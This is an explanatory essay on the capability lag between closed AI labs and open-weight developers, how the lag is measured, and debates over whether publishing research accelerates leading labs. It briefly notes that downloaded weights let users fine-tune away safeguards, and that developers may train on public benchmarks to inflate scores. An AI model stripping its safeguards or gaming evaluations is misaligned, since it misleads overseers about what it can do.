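# How Far Ahead Closed AI Labs Are and How Much They Gain from Open Research

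## Open and closed developers, and the claim about them

Large AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, consist mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Long and expensive training sets their values, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access to the models over the internet. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, put theirs online for anyone to download, and on 1 December 2026 Amazon did the same with its model Ergo.

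Closed labs' models are months ahead of open ones overall. People often conclude from this that closed labs have little to learn from open research, and that publishing it therefore hardly speeds them up. Evidence that closed labs are ahead does not by itself support either conclusion.

### What a developer can open

A closed lab is a developer that lets outsiders use its strongest models only through its own or its partners' services, and keeps the weights and most of its methods private. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model, from the user's side, as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The procedure may involve several models, or extra processing before and after, and the user cannot see whether it does. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. The paper's definition also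 requires the release of the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that people who download a model's weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and get around its safeguards, and that the developer can never recall it. But users can't rebuild the model from scratch with the weights alone, because that also takes the training data and the training code.

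This is why "open source" is usually the wrong name. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Smith, Patel and colleagues' *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises that definition as four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The definition doesn't require developers to release the full training data, only sufficiently detailed information about it. Few developers provide even that. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the browser maker Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found the required information in none of them. Fully open models do exist, mostly outside the big companies. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on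 public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Smith and colleagues also count the models of the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, as fully open source.

Open research means methods, experiments, code and findings that anyone may use, and it can be published without a model. In 2024 Keller Jordan and six co-authors wrote a blog post about Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights at each step of training). *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reported a side effect of Muon in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text. Developers can also release weights while publishing very little of the research behind them. Companies often publish a technical paper or a "model card" alongside a new model, but according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) these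 typically contain too little information for anyone to replicate the model.

So a developer can be open in one sense and closed in another, as nearly all the big ones are. Moonshot's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it on 23 October 2026, when customers could use it only through Moonshot's apps and its API (the connection through which other software sends requests to a model). Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release a day later. The best "open" model in the world was therefore technically closed for its first twelve days, and Moonshot still hasn't fully disclosed how it was trained. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the stage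 that comes after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. It lists the parts of its training system that it improved but doesn't explain how it improved them. It had published a technical report on Kimi K3, so outsiders know more about that model than about the changes that produced K3.1 Pro.

Amazon (2026) accurately describes Ergo as "fully open-weights", but its own licence sets conditions. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, explains that companies may use, modify and even sell the model, but a firm that hosts it for others needs a separate contract once its corporate group's total revenue, from Ergo or anything else, passes $20 million in twelve months. The licence also bars anyone from using Ergo to reconstruct its training data, so the openness does not extend to the data. Anyone can download Ergo, but far fewer people can run it, because the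 smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips or four of its newer GB300s.

OpenAI is the oddest case. Its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is closed, but its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced two open-weight models under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence has far fewer restrictions than that of Amazon, which advertises openness. The licence covers little beyond the weights. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates releases component by component, has blank entries for gpt-oss under training data and training code. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the data in one sentence, as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI also wrote there that post-training resembled that of o4-mini, one of its closed models.

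The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment that governments commissioned from a panel of scientists, arranges such cases on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open. With recent examples it looks roughly like this:

| What outsiders get | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an app or API | GPT-6 Astra | Amazon |
| Weights, under the developer's own licence | Amazon Ergo | KIberblick |
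| Weights, under a standard open-source licence | gpt-oss | European Open Source AI Index |
| Weights and an account of the training methods, but no training data | DeepSeek-R1 | Smith and colleagues |
| Weights, training data and training code | The Swiss national model | Mozilla |

The order is rough because licence terms and disclosure are separate. The disclosure of methods matters more than the licence for working out who learns from whom.

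### Which side trails

The phrase "closed labs' lag" suggests that closed labs are behind. On aggregate measures the order is the reverse: open-weight models trail closed ones.

Lag is the time between when the first closed model reaches a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and when the first open-weight model does. For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two to seven months, depending on the model and the skill.

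A score gap is the difference between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date, measured in points rather than days. On 3 December 2026, the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. A gap is meaningful only relative to its scale. On a different scale from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) found Kimi three points behind the closed leader on launch day, at 55 against 58. The research group Epoch AI builds another widely used scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by statistically combining many benchmarks into a single number. Its *Open-weight models* equates an average gap of eight ECI points with a lag of four months.

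All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, the strongest of which make up the public frontier. Labs also have unreleased models, and the strongest models in existence, released or not, make up the internal frontier. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, in which case the real lead is longer than the public one.

### Three claims in one

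Taken apart, the common claim reads:

1. Closed labs are ahead of open developers by some months.
2. They gain less than other developers from open research.
3. So open research barely speeds them up.

The first claim, about scores, holds in aggregate. The second is about spillovers, the benefits that one developer's research gives to another without full payment. For example, OpenAI built gpt-oss with rotary positional embedding, a way of encoding where each word stands in a text, which researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology had published in 2021. The spillover is the work OpenAI saved by not having to invent the method itself.

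The second claim follows from the first only if the leading labs have already found whatever open researchers publish. That would be guaranteed only if AI progress followed a single path, with the leader having passed every earlier point. A model's overall strength combines many separate skills and techniques, so a lab can lead overall while trailing on some of them. Amazon's comparison table for Ergo shows this for skills. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 75.2, while on Terminal-Bench Science they score 35.7 and 70.2. These results show that an overall lead can hide a lot of unevenness, but a high score on one benchmark does not prove that Moonshot has a method that Anthropic lacks. Most of the scores also come from Amazon's own test runs.

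An example with invented numbers shows how a closed lab that is far ahead can still gain from a published technique. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose a closed lab has 100 units of compute and methods ten times as efficient as some baseline, which gives it 1,000 units of effective compute. An open developer has 20 units and methods six times as efficient, which gives it 120. Part of the open developer's efficiency comes from a trick that the lab missed, which makes training 10% more efficient and accounts for about 11 of the 120 units. When the open developer publishes the trick, the lab gains 100 units. Both gain 10%, but the lab's absolute gain is about nine times as large. This assumes that the trick still works on the lab's larger training runs and does not duplicate something the lab already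 does. Those assumptions will often fail, but we cannot tell how often from the size of the lead.

Being ahead may even help a lab get more out of other people's work. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise, test and use outside knowledge, which depends on the firm's own research. For example, a company with hundreds of researchers and spare chips could find out within a week whether a newly published training method works on a large model, while a company with ten engineers might have no way to test it, even though both can read the paper for free.

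The second claim still has some merit, especially for weights. A start-up that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets, in an afternoon, a model it could never have trained, while Anthropic, which already has stronger models, gains much less from it. But gaining less than a start-up doesn't justify the word "barely" in the third claim, because a lab could gain less than anyone else in the industry and still save months.

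Knowledge also moves the other way, which makes the lag a poor guide to the worth of open research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, define distillation as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". A developer might send a closed model a hundred thousand programming questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them. To the extent that open developers do this, a short lag partly reflects the closed labs' own work coming back to them as competition. (Amazon's licence for Ergo, KIberblick observes, has no rule on whether customers may train other models on its outputs.)

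### Who relies on the claim

Researchers encounter the claim when deciding whether to publish. Someone who has found a cheaper way to train models, but worries that publishing it would speed up the leading labs, needs the third part of the claim to be true. Good evidence for the first part, that the labs are ahead, does not address this worry, though people often offer it as an answer.

Companies deciding whether to release weights have a narrower interest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* safety documentation records that, before the release, the company considered whether the larger model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially to simulate an attacker and concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests, one or more existing open models already came close. The relevant comparison was with other open models, since an attacker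 could already download those. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot made a different sort of decision, cutting hacking data before it released the weights. Neither decision depended on what closed labs learn from open ones.

The first part of the claim is the useful one for governments, because it bears on how soon a capability will spread. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the weeks before September 2026 and decided against it. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. That leaves officials to plan around the delay between closed and open models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks matched closed models from six to seven months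 earlier. If that interval holds, anyone will be able to download a model with a given hacking skill about half a year after the skill first appears in a closed model, where the developer can still monitor users and cut them off.

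## Four positions on the lead and on open research

Most people in this debate accept that closed labs are some months ahead. They disagree about what that means for someone deciding whether to publish, and most hold one of four views. Several of the original texts date from 2021 to 2023, when open models were far weaker and labs disclosed different things. They are still the clearest statements of the arguments, but they are poor evidence about the industry in late 2026.

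### Closed labs already know

In 2021 a group of online volunteers called EleutherAI was building a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and intended to give the weights away. People repeatedly objected that this was unsafe. In a short essay, EleutherAI answered that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened the moment OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that such a model was possible and that building one mostly required spending more money on a known design. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best. EleutherAI could already list six similar efforts, including Google's Switch Transformer and Huawei's PanGu-α.

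EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It argued that withholding the weights would mostly hold back researchers with little money. They needed the weights to study what goes on inside a model, which is called interpretability, and some of the abilities worth studying appeared only in large models.

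This is a good argument about GPT-3, but GPT-3 was unusual because OpenAI had published how to build it. Labs have mostly stopped publishing such details. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. EleutherAI also said it would not have released a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. Its essay therefore supports publishing what the leading labs already have, but gives much less support for publishing new discoveries.

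Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general case for publishing in 2023. He had helped to start ARC Evals (now METR), which tests whether AI models can do dangerous things, and the group had to decide how much of its work to publish. Most of the material concerned language model agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or browsing the web. Christiano agreed that publishing test results and descriptions of what agents could do would attract investment and speed the field up a little. But he expected the people pushing progress hardest to be the least affected, because they worked with the models every day and already knew their strengths well. They were also moving so fast that chips and trained staff were running short, so further excitement would have less and less effect. Governments and the public knew much less, and might act differently if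 they knew more. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

Christiano also thought the harm was smaller than it looked, because some of the lost time comes back. An easy improvement to agents that someone finds today can't be found again later, when more money arrives. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems to study was worth at least twice as much as a day in 2023. At exactly twice the value, getting back half a day would make up for the full day lost, while getting back a fifth of a day would make up for only 0.4 of it.

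His reasoning also implies that the figure has probably fallen since. He thought that neglected areas return more time than crowded ones, and that very crowded ones could have a negative return. Agents were neglected in 2023 but are now the industry's main business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025.

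With the two authors combined, the position looks like this:

1. The leading labs have already found most of what outsiders publish, or soon would without help.
2. So publication mainly informs everyone else, including safety researchers and governments.
3. What those people learn reduces the danger by more than the labs' small speed-up increases it.
4. Therefore outsiders should generally publish.

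The argument depends on the factual claim in the first line. Christiano supported it with the history of chain of thought, a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Outsiders independently came up with it several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. Other alignment researchers (people who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) have added that useful ideas for improving models are rarer than outsiders think, and that people who can't see what the labs are doing tend to overrate the novelty of their own insights. They also argue that even a good idea is worth little until somebody has shown that it works, because labs have too many ideas to try them all.

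The same researchers would, however, think twice about publishing a trick that makes training cheaper and has already worked in small or medium-sized experiments. Christiano's argument doesn't cover such tricks either, because he was defending the sharing of information about what models can do, along with the small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from it. A lab's engineers may learn little from an outsider's description of their own model, but they are well placed to use a better training method.

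### Publishing feeds the labs that can use it best

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that sees advanced AI as a threat to human survival, asked interpretability researchers to keep to themselves any understanding that could significantly improve the strongest models. He has long supported interpretability, but he worried that someone who understands why a model works might also see how to make it work better. Researchers could still share such understanding within a network of people at different organisations who had all promised not to use it to improve those models.

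Soares thought that if interpretability became good enough to make AI much safer, it would start to produce serious capability improvements before it reached that stage, and researchers would need to go private before then. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that helping it grow was important. Secrecy would hinder that growth, so he did not want it yet. He admitted that secrecy slows research down. He also thought it far more urgent to stop people openly publishing research whose whole purpose is to make models stronger.

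Others went further and argued that nearly all AI research, including safety research, should stay among trusted people. In their view, safety researchers are racing to solve their problem before developers build a system that nobody can control, so a paper that helps both groups does harm if it helps the developers more. The developers have many more people and far more money, and they can use almost anything that makes AI easier to understand or more useful. People who take this view also don't think an idea is safe to discuss just because it is already public. Many public ideas haven't reached everyone who could exploit them, so drawing attention to one still does some harm.

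The problem with this is that safety researchers also need to read each other's work. Critics replied that people cannot do their best thinking on a hard problem under a rule of near-total secrecy. The rule also treats an explanation of textbook deep learning as the same sort of risk as a tested method for halving training costs, though a lab would gain almost nothing from the textbook material.

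Some of Soares's MIRI colleagues have since proposed legal limits instead of relying on persuasion. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Soares left the decision to each researcher, but under this plan governments would make it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

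A model by Pilz and colleagues suggests why the biggest labs would gain the most from a paper that everyone can read. In the model, a developer who invests *i* dollars in training compute gets performance *p* = *f*(*i*), and the function *f* rises over time as chips and methods improve. Each improvement lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance and raises the performance that a given investment buys. They call these the access effect and the performance effect. People who say that open research makes competition between labs more equal are usually thinking only of the access effect.

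An example with invented numbers shows how the two work together. Suppose that a new ability, such as finding security flaws without help, needs 1,000 units of effective compute. A large lab has 100 units of raw compute, a start-up has 25 and a university group has 5. When methods are ten times as efficient as a baseline, only the lab gets the ability. The start-up gets it once methods are 40 times as efficient, but by then the lab has 4,000 units of effective compute and may have found abilities that nobody else has seen. The university group has to wait until methods are 200 times as efficient. Each published improvement brings the smaller developers closer to the original ability while also increasing the lab's effective compute.

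The argument has two factual premises. The first is that closed labs lack some of what outsiders publish, and the second is that once they have it, they can do more with it than anyone else can. Pilz and colleagues support only the second, because they assume that every developer gets each improvement at the same time. If a lab found an improvement a year before an outsider published it, publication helps only the lab's competitors.

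### No secret lasts

In early April 2023, a memo titled "We Have No Moat" circulated inside Google. Its author, whom Fortune (2023) identified as the senior engineer Luke Sernau, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could protect its advantage against open developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote in an introductory note that they disagreed with it.

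On secrecy, Sernau argued that Google's researchers regularly left for other companies, so Google had to assume that those companies knew everything it knew. He added that OpenAI had hired away so many senior people that Google was, in effect, already sharing its research with its main competitor.

Other parts of the memo have aged badly. Sernau thought that giant models were slowing Google down, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Three years later, customers pay Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year, and the strongest open-weight models are also giant. The point about staff has aged better. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that struggle to keep elite researchers even when they offer enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. In late July 2026, for example, Lilian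 Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded. Axios calls the leading companies a single connected ecosystem, since they also invest in one another and rent computing from the same cloud providers.

California law also helps ideas spread between companies. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that it restricts contract clauses that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. In *Open vs. Closed*, Stanley (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that a large part of the reason companies pay so much for each other's staff is "to bring ideas with them".

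Knowledge can also leave a lab without anyone changing jobs. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, describe a cycle in which a closed lab makes a research breakthrough, uses it to build a strong model and sells access. Other developers, now knowing what is possible, study the product, work out the main advances and copy them, partly through distillation. "Nothing stays secret forever", they write, and they estimate that open developers have taken about half as long to catch up in each new era of models as in the one before. Dylan Patel, who had distanced himself from Sernau's memo in 2023, is a co-author.

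One position is that the lead will stay short whatever outsiders publish. On this view, the industry's important ideas spread within months, so a researcher who holds back a paper mostly delays something that would have spread anyway. The argument depends on knowledge escaping the labs about as fast as they produce it.

Job moves are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic carries ideas from one closed lab to another, and the public may learn nothing. In 2026, someone replying to Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* had the impression that labs successfully keep many trade secrets from public researchers, and that much more knowledge passes between labs than from labs to open developers.

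A lab can also keep its lead even if none of its secrets last. Suppose every discovery leaks after exactly six months. A lab that keeps making discoveries will always have six months' worth that nobody else knows, so it stays six months ahead. Meanwhile, the lab can read openly published papers the day they appear. Leaks therefore help explain how open developers keep up, but we can infer very little from them about how much the labs gain from open research.

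### Compute decides

Some people conclude from the same job moves that ideas have little effect on who is ahead. Sebastian Raschka, whose comparison of open and closed models appeared in the last section, takes this view in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026). He does not expect any company to have a technology that no other company has, because researchers change labs so often. He thinks developers differ instead in the money and hardware available to put the ideas into practice.

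This position holds that everyone has roughly the same ideas, but only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, which produce the strongest models. The lead therefore depends mainly on spending on chips, and publishing or withholding a method changes it only slightly. The main statistical support for this view comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute.

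On the same podcast, Lambert agreed that ideas move freely but put more weight on human effort and company culture. He attributed Anthropic's success in coding to an early and stubborn bet on it, and thought it helped that the company seemed the least chaotic of the big labs. A few months later, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he called it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute the closed labs had for training and research. The smaller-than-expected gap is a reason to doubt that compute alone determines the lead. Either open developers make up for having less compute with skill, or they get help from elsewhere, perhaps including the closed models themselves.

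Even if this position is right, publishing can speed up the leading developer without changing the order of developers. If everyone gets the same ideas and the labs have most of the chips, the labs can apply a new idea on the largest scale, which is what worries people who want researchers to keep quiet. The position therefore doesn't by itself justify publishing, although it makes any single method look unimportant.

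### Where the four part

The most familiar disagreement is over the size of the lead, and a lead in scores is not the same as a lead in knowledge. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for 2026 compares the scores of models that anyone can use. Buck and Anders tried to estimate the lead in knowledge. Buck, a safety researcher who works outside the labs but often talks to their staff, asked himself how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by joining a lab. His answer was about two and a half months, close to the median guess of the lab employees he had asked. This is not an estimate of the labs' technical lead, because he counted only information that helps make AI go well. He also already hears rumours and the occasional leak, so someone who relies on published papers would be further behind.

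A short lead in knowledge makes it less likely that the labs already know what outsiders publish. If the labs were five years ahead, they would very probably have already found almost everything outsiders are publishing now. If they are only a few months ahead, outsiders are working on many of the same problems at nearly the same time, and will solve some of them first. People often defend publication by saying both that labs already know everything and that no lab can keep a secret for long. Both claims can be true, but each makes the other less likely, because a lab whose knowledge keeps leaking has fewer private findings for outsiders to rediscover.

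It is harder to find out how much the labs don't know, because they have no reason to publish it. The available evidence is anecdotal and mixed. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, before Google DeepMind published them. But they also recall that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Such anecdotes are probably also a biased sample, because employees are more likely to mention that their lab had an idea first than that it took one from someone else's paper.

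A lab can also fail to learn from a paper it could easily have used. Another reply to Buck and Anders suggested that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as large companies have often dismissed the start-ups that later overtook them. If this happens a lot, publishing speeds up the labs less than one would expect from their budgets, even when the idea is new to them.

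Whether labs or their competitors gain more from a shared idea also depends on the scale it requires and on whether the leaders can still improve at the tasks it helps with. A method that pays off only in enormous training runs is useful to a handful of companies, while a way to get more out of a small model could help a start-up more than a lab that already has something better. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a cheaper training method no longer makes the best digit reader meaningfully better, but it lets more people build one. General-purpose models can usually still be improved, which favours the developers who can afford to improve them.

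The last disagreement is about values, and better measurements won't settle it. Pilz and colleagues see some good in a lead because they expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors. The delay before others can build the same thing gives time to prepare defences, for instance by using the stronger model to find and fix security flaws. Stanley takes nearly the opposite view because he fears that a few companies or one government will control the technology. He values open research because it spreads expertise and makes such control less likely. EleutherAI was closer to Stanley, since it wanted society as a whole to study these models.

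Soares and his MIRI colleagues care less about the gap between the leading developer and the next than about how soon anyone builds a system that humans cannot control. A paper that helped open developers catch up would not reassure them if it also sped up the leader. Stanley could count the same paper as a success as long as the gap narrowed.

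## How large the lag is and how it is measured

Most 2026 estimates put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones, and the longest put the lag at ten months. The estimates vary partly because the lag itself changes, since one strong open release can cut it by months overnight. The rest of the variation comes from which tests researchers use, how they treat near-ties, and what date they choose for the comparison.

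### From a score to a number of days

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is an example of how to calculate a lag. Moonshot released the weights on 20 April 2026, and the model scores 151.60 on the ECI in the table behind Epoch AI's May 2026 lag estimate. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) score slightly below Kimi K2.6, at 150.21 and 149.71. The first closed model with a higher score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45 and was released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was released 153 days later, a lag of about five months.

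Some closed models from the summer of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, have no ECI in the table. If one of them was already better than Kimi K2.6, the true lag is longer.

The measured lag can also depend on score differences too small for any user to notice. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, scores 148.22 on the ECI, just above the 148.13 of OpenAI's o3-pro. The first closed model to beat it was therefore GPT-5, released 173 days earlier. If Kimi K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point lower, the first closed model above it would have been o3-pro, from June 2025, and the lag would have been 231 days.

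Epoch AI deals with this by treating the scores as uncertain. It repeatedly resamples its whole collection of benchmark results at random, so that some results appear several times and others drop out, and recalculates every model's ECI each time. If an open model beats a closed one in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch counts the open model as having plausibly caught up. Epoch made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open-weight model available on each day, and found an average lag of four months.

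That rule is generous to open models, because one that scores below its closed counterpart in nine repetitions out of ten still counts as matching it. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from the headline figure of four months to six. The stricter test is closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

### Points and months

Over the same five months, the average score gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Knowing where such scales come from helps explain what a point means.

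They use item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), explains its own version in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. Models take the place of students and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

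p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. Statistical software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because each task has its own difficulty, researchers can compare models that took partly different tests. This is useful because the tests of 2023 are far too easy for the models of 2026.

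On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

To turn a gap in points into months, we also need to know how fast closed models improve. An eight-point gap is a lag of 6.4 months if closed models gain 15 ECI points a year (8 ÷ 15 × 12), but only four months if they gain 24.

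Epoch AI's two averages for the lag, eight points and four months, are consistent only if closed labs gain 24 points a year, and they have been slower than that. In Epoch's table, the best closed score rose from about 128 in mid-April 2024 to 147 a year later and 159 by late April 2026, a gain of roughly 20 points in the first year and 12 in the second. Epoch compares eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover. The allowance for near-ties probably explains much of the mismatch. The stricter figure of six months implies 16 points a year, which is between the gains of those two years.

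The score gap and the lag can also change independently. On 20 April 2026, the best closed model in the table was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap widened to 7.8 points. The lag grew by only those three days, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to have passed Kimi's score.

### When to stop the clock

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind at release. No open model in Epoch's table passed GPT-5 over the next twelve weeks, so by 19 April the lag had reached 255 days. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and cut the lag to 153 days.

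Measuring on release day therefore captures the lag when it is smallest. If a new leading open model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 64 to 154 days before each new release, averaging 109 days. An estimate based only on release days would be about two months, compared with more than three and a half months for an average over all days.

Raschka gives both kinds of figure for late 2026. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis because the tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December, although the model itself had not changed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release and 177 two days later. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at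 release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

The lag also depends on which date counts as the model's release. Moonshot's customers could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, and counting to that day gives a lag of only 52 days. This number might be more relevant to most customers, but nobody could download the model yet, and people are interested in open-weight models largely because of what they can do with the weights.

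All these figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched. Open developers have not yet matched Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader in Raschka's comparison, so the figures don't show how long that will take. If a closed lab makes an unusually large jump, the measured lag can stay short for months before it reflects the jump.

### Tests that developers have seen

Developers can train a model for a public benchmark, either deliberately, by building practice tasks that closely resemble it, or by accident, when its questions turn up in the training data. If open developers do this more than closed labs, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

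DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example. On DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Outsiders cannot freely read the tasks in two of the benchmarks: PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

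| Test | Access to the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (coding) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Restricted | 46% | 63% | 79% |

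DeepSeek V4 Pro is five percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public coding test and 16 points behind on the private one. Training for the public test would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty. When every model scores above 90%, as on the mathematics test, a better model can't score much higher than the others. DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though they are public. The results in the table therefore support the suspicion about public tests, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from training for them.

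GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, followed a similar pattern. Z.ai rated it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, significantly below even Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

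CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. In practice the two comparisons have been close, because the leading Chinese models it tested were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. In November 2025, CAISI had likewise found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model up to then but still behind the leading American ones.

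A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks, made in 2026, supports the same conclusion. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each counts as a lag of about 4.3 months. The recent lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

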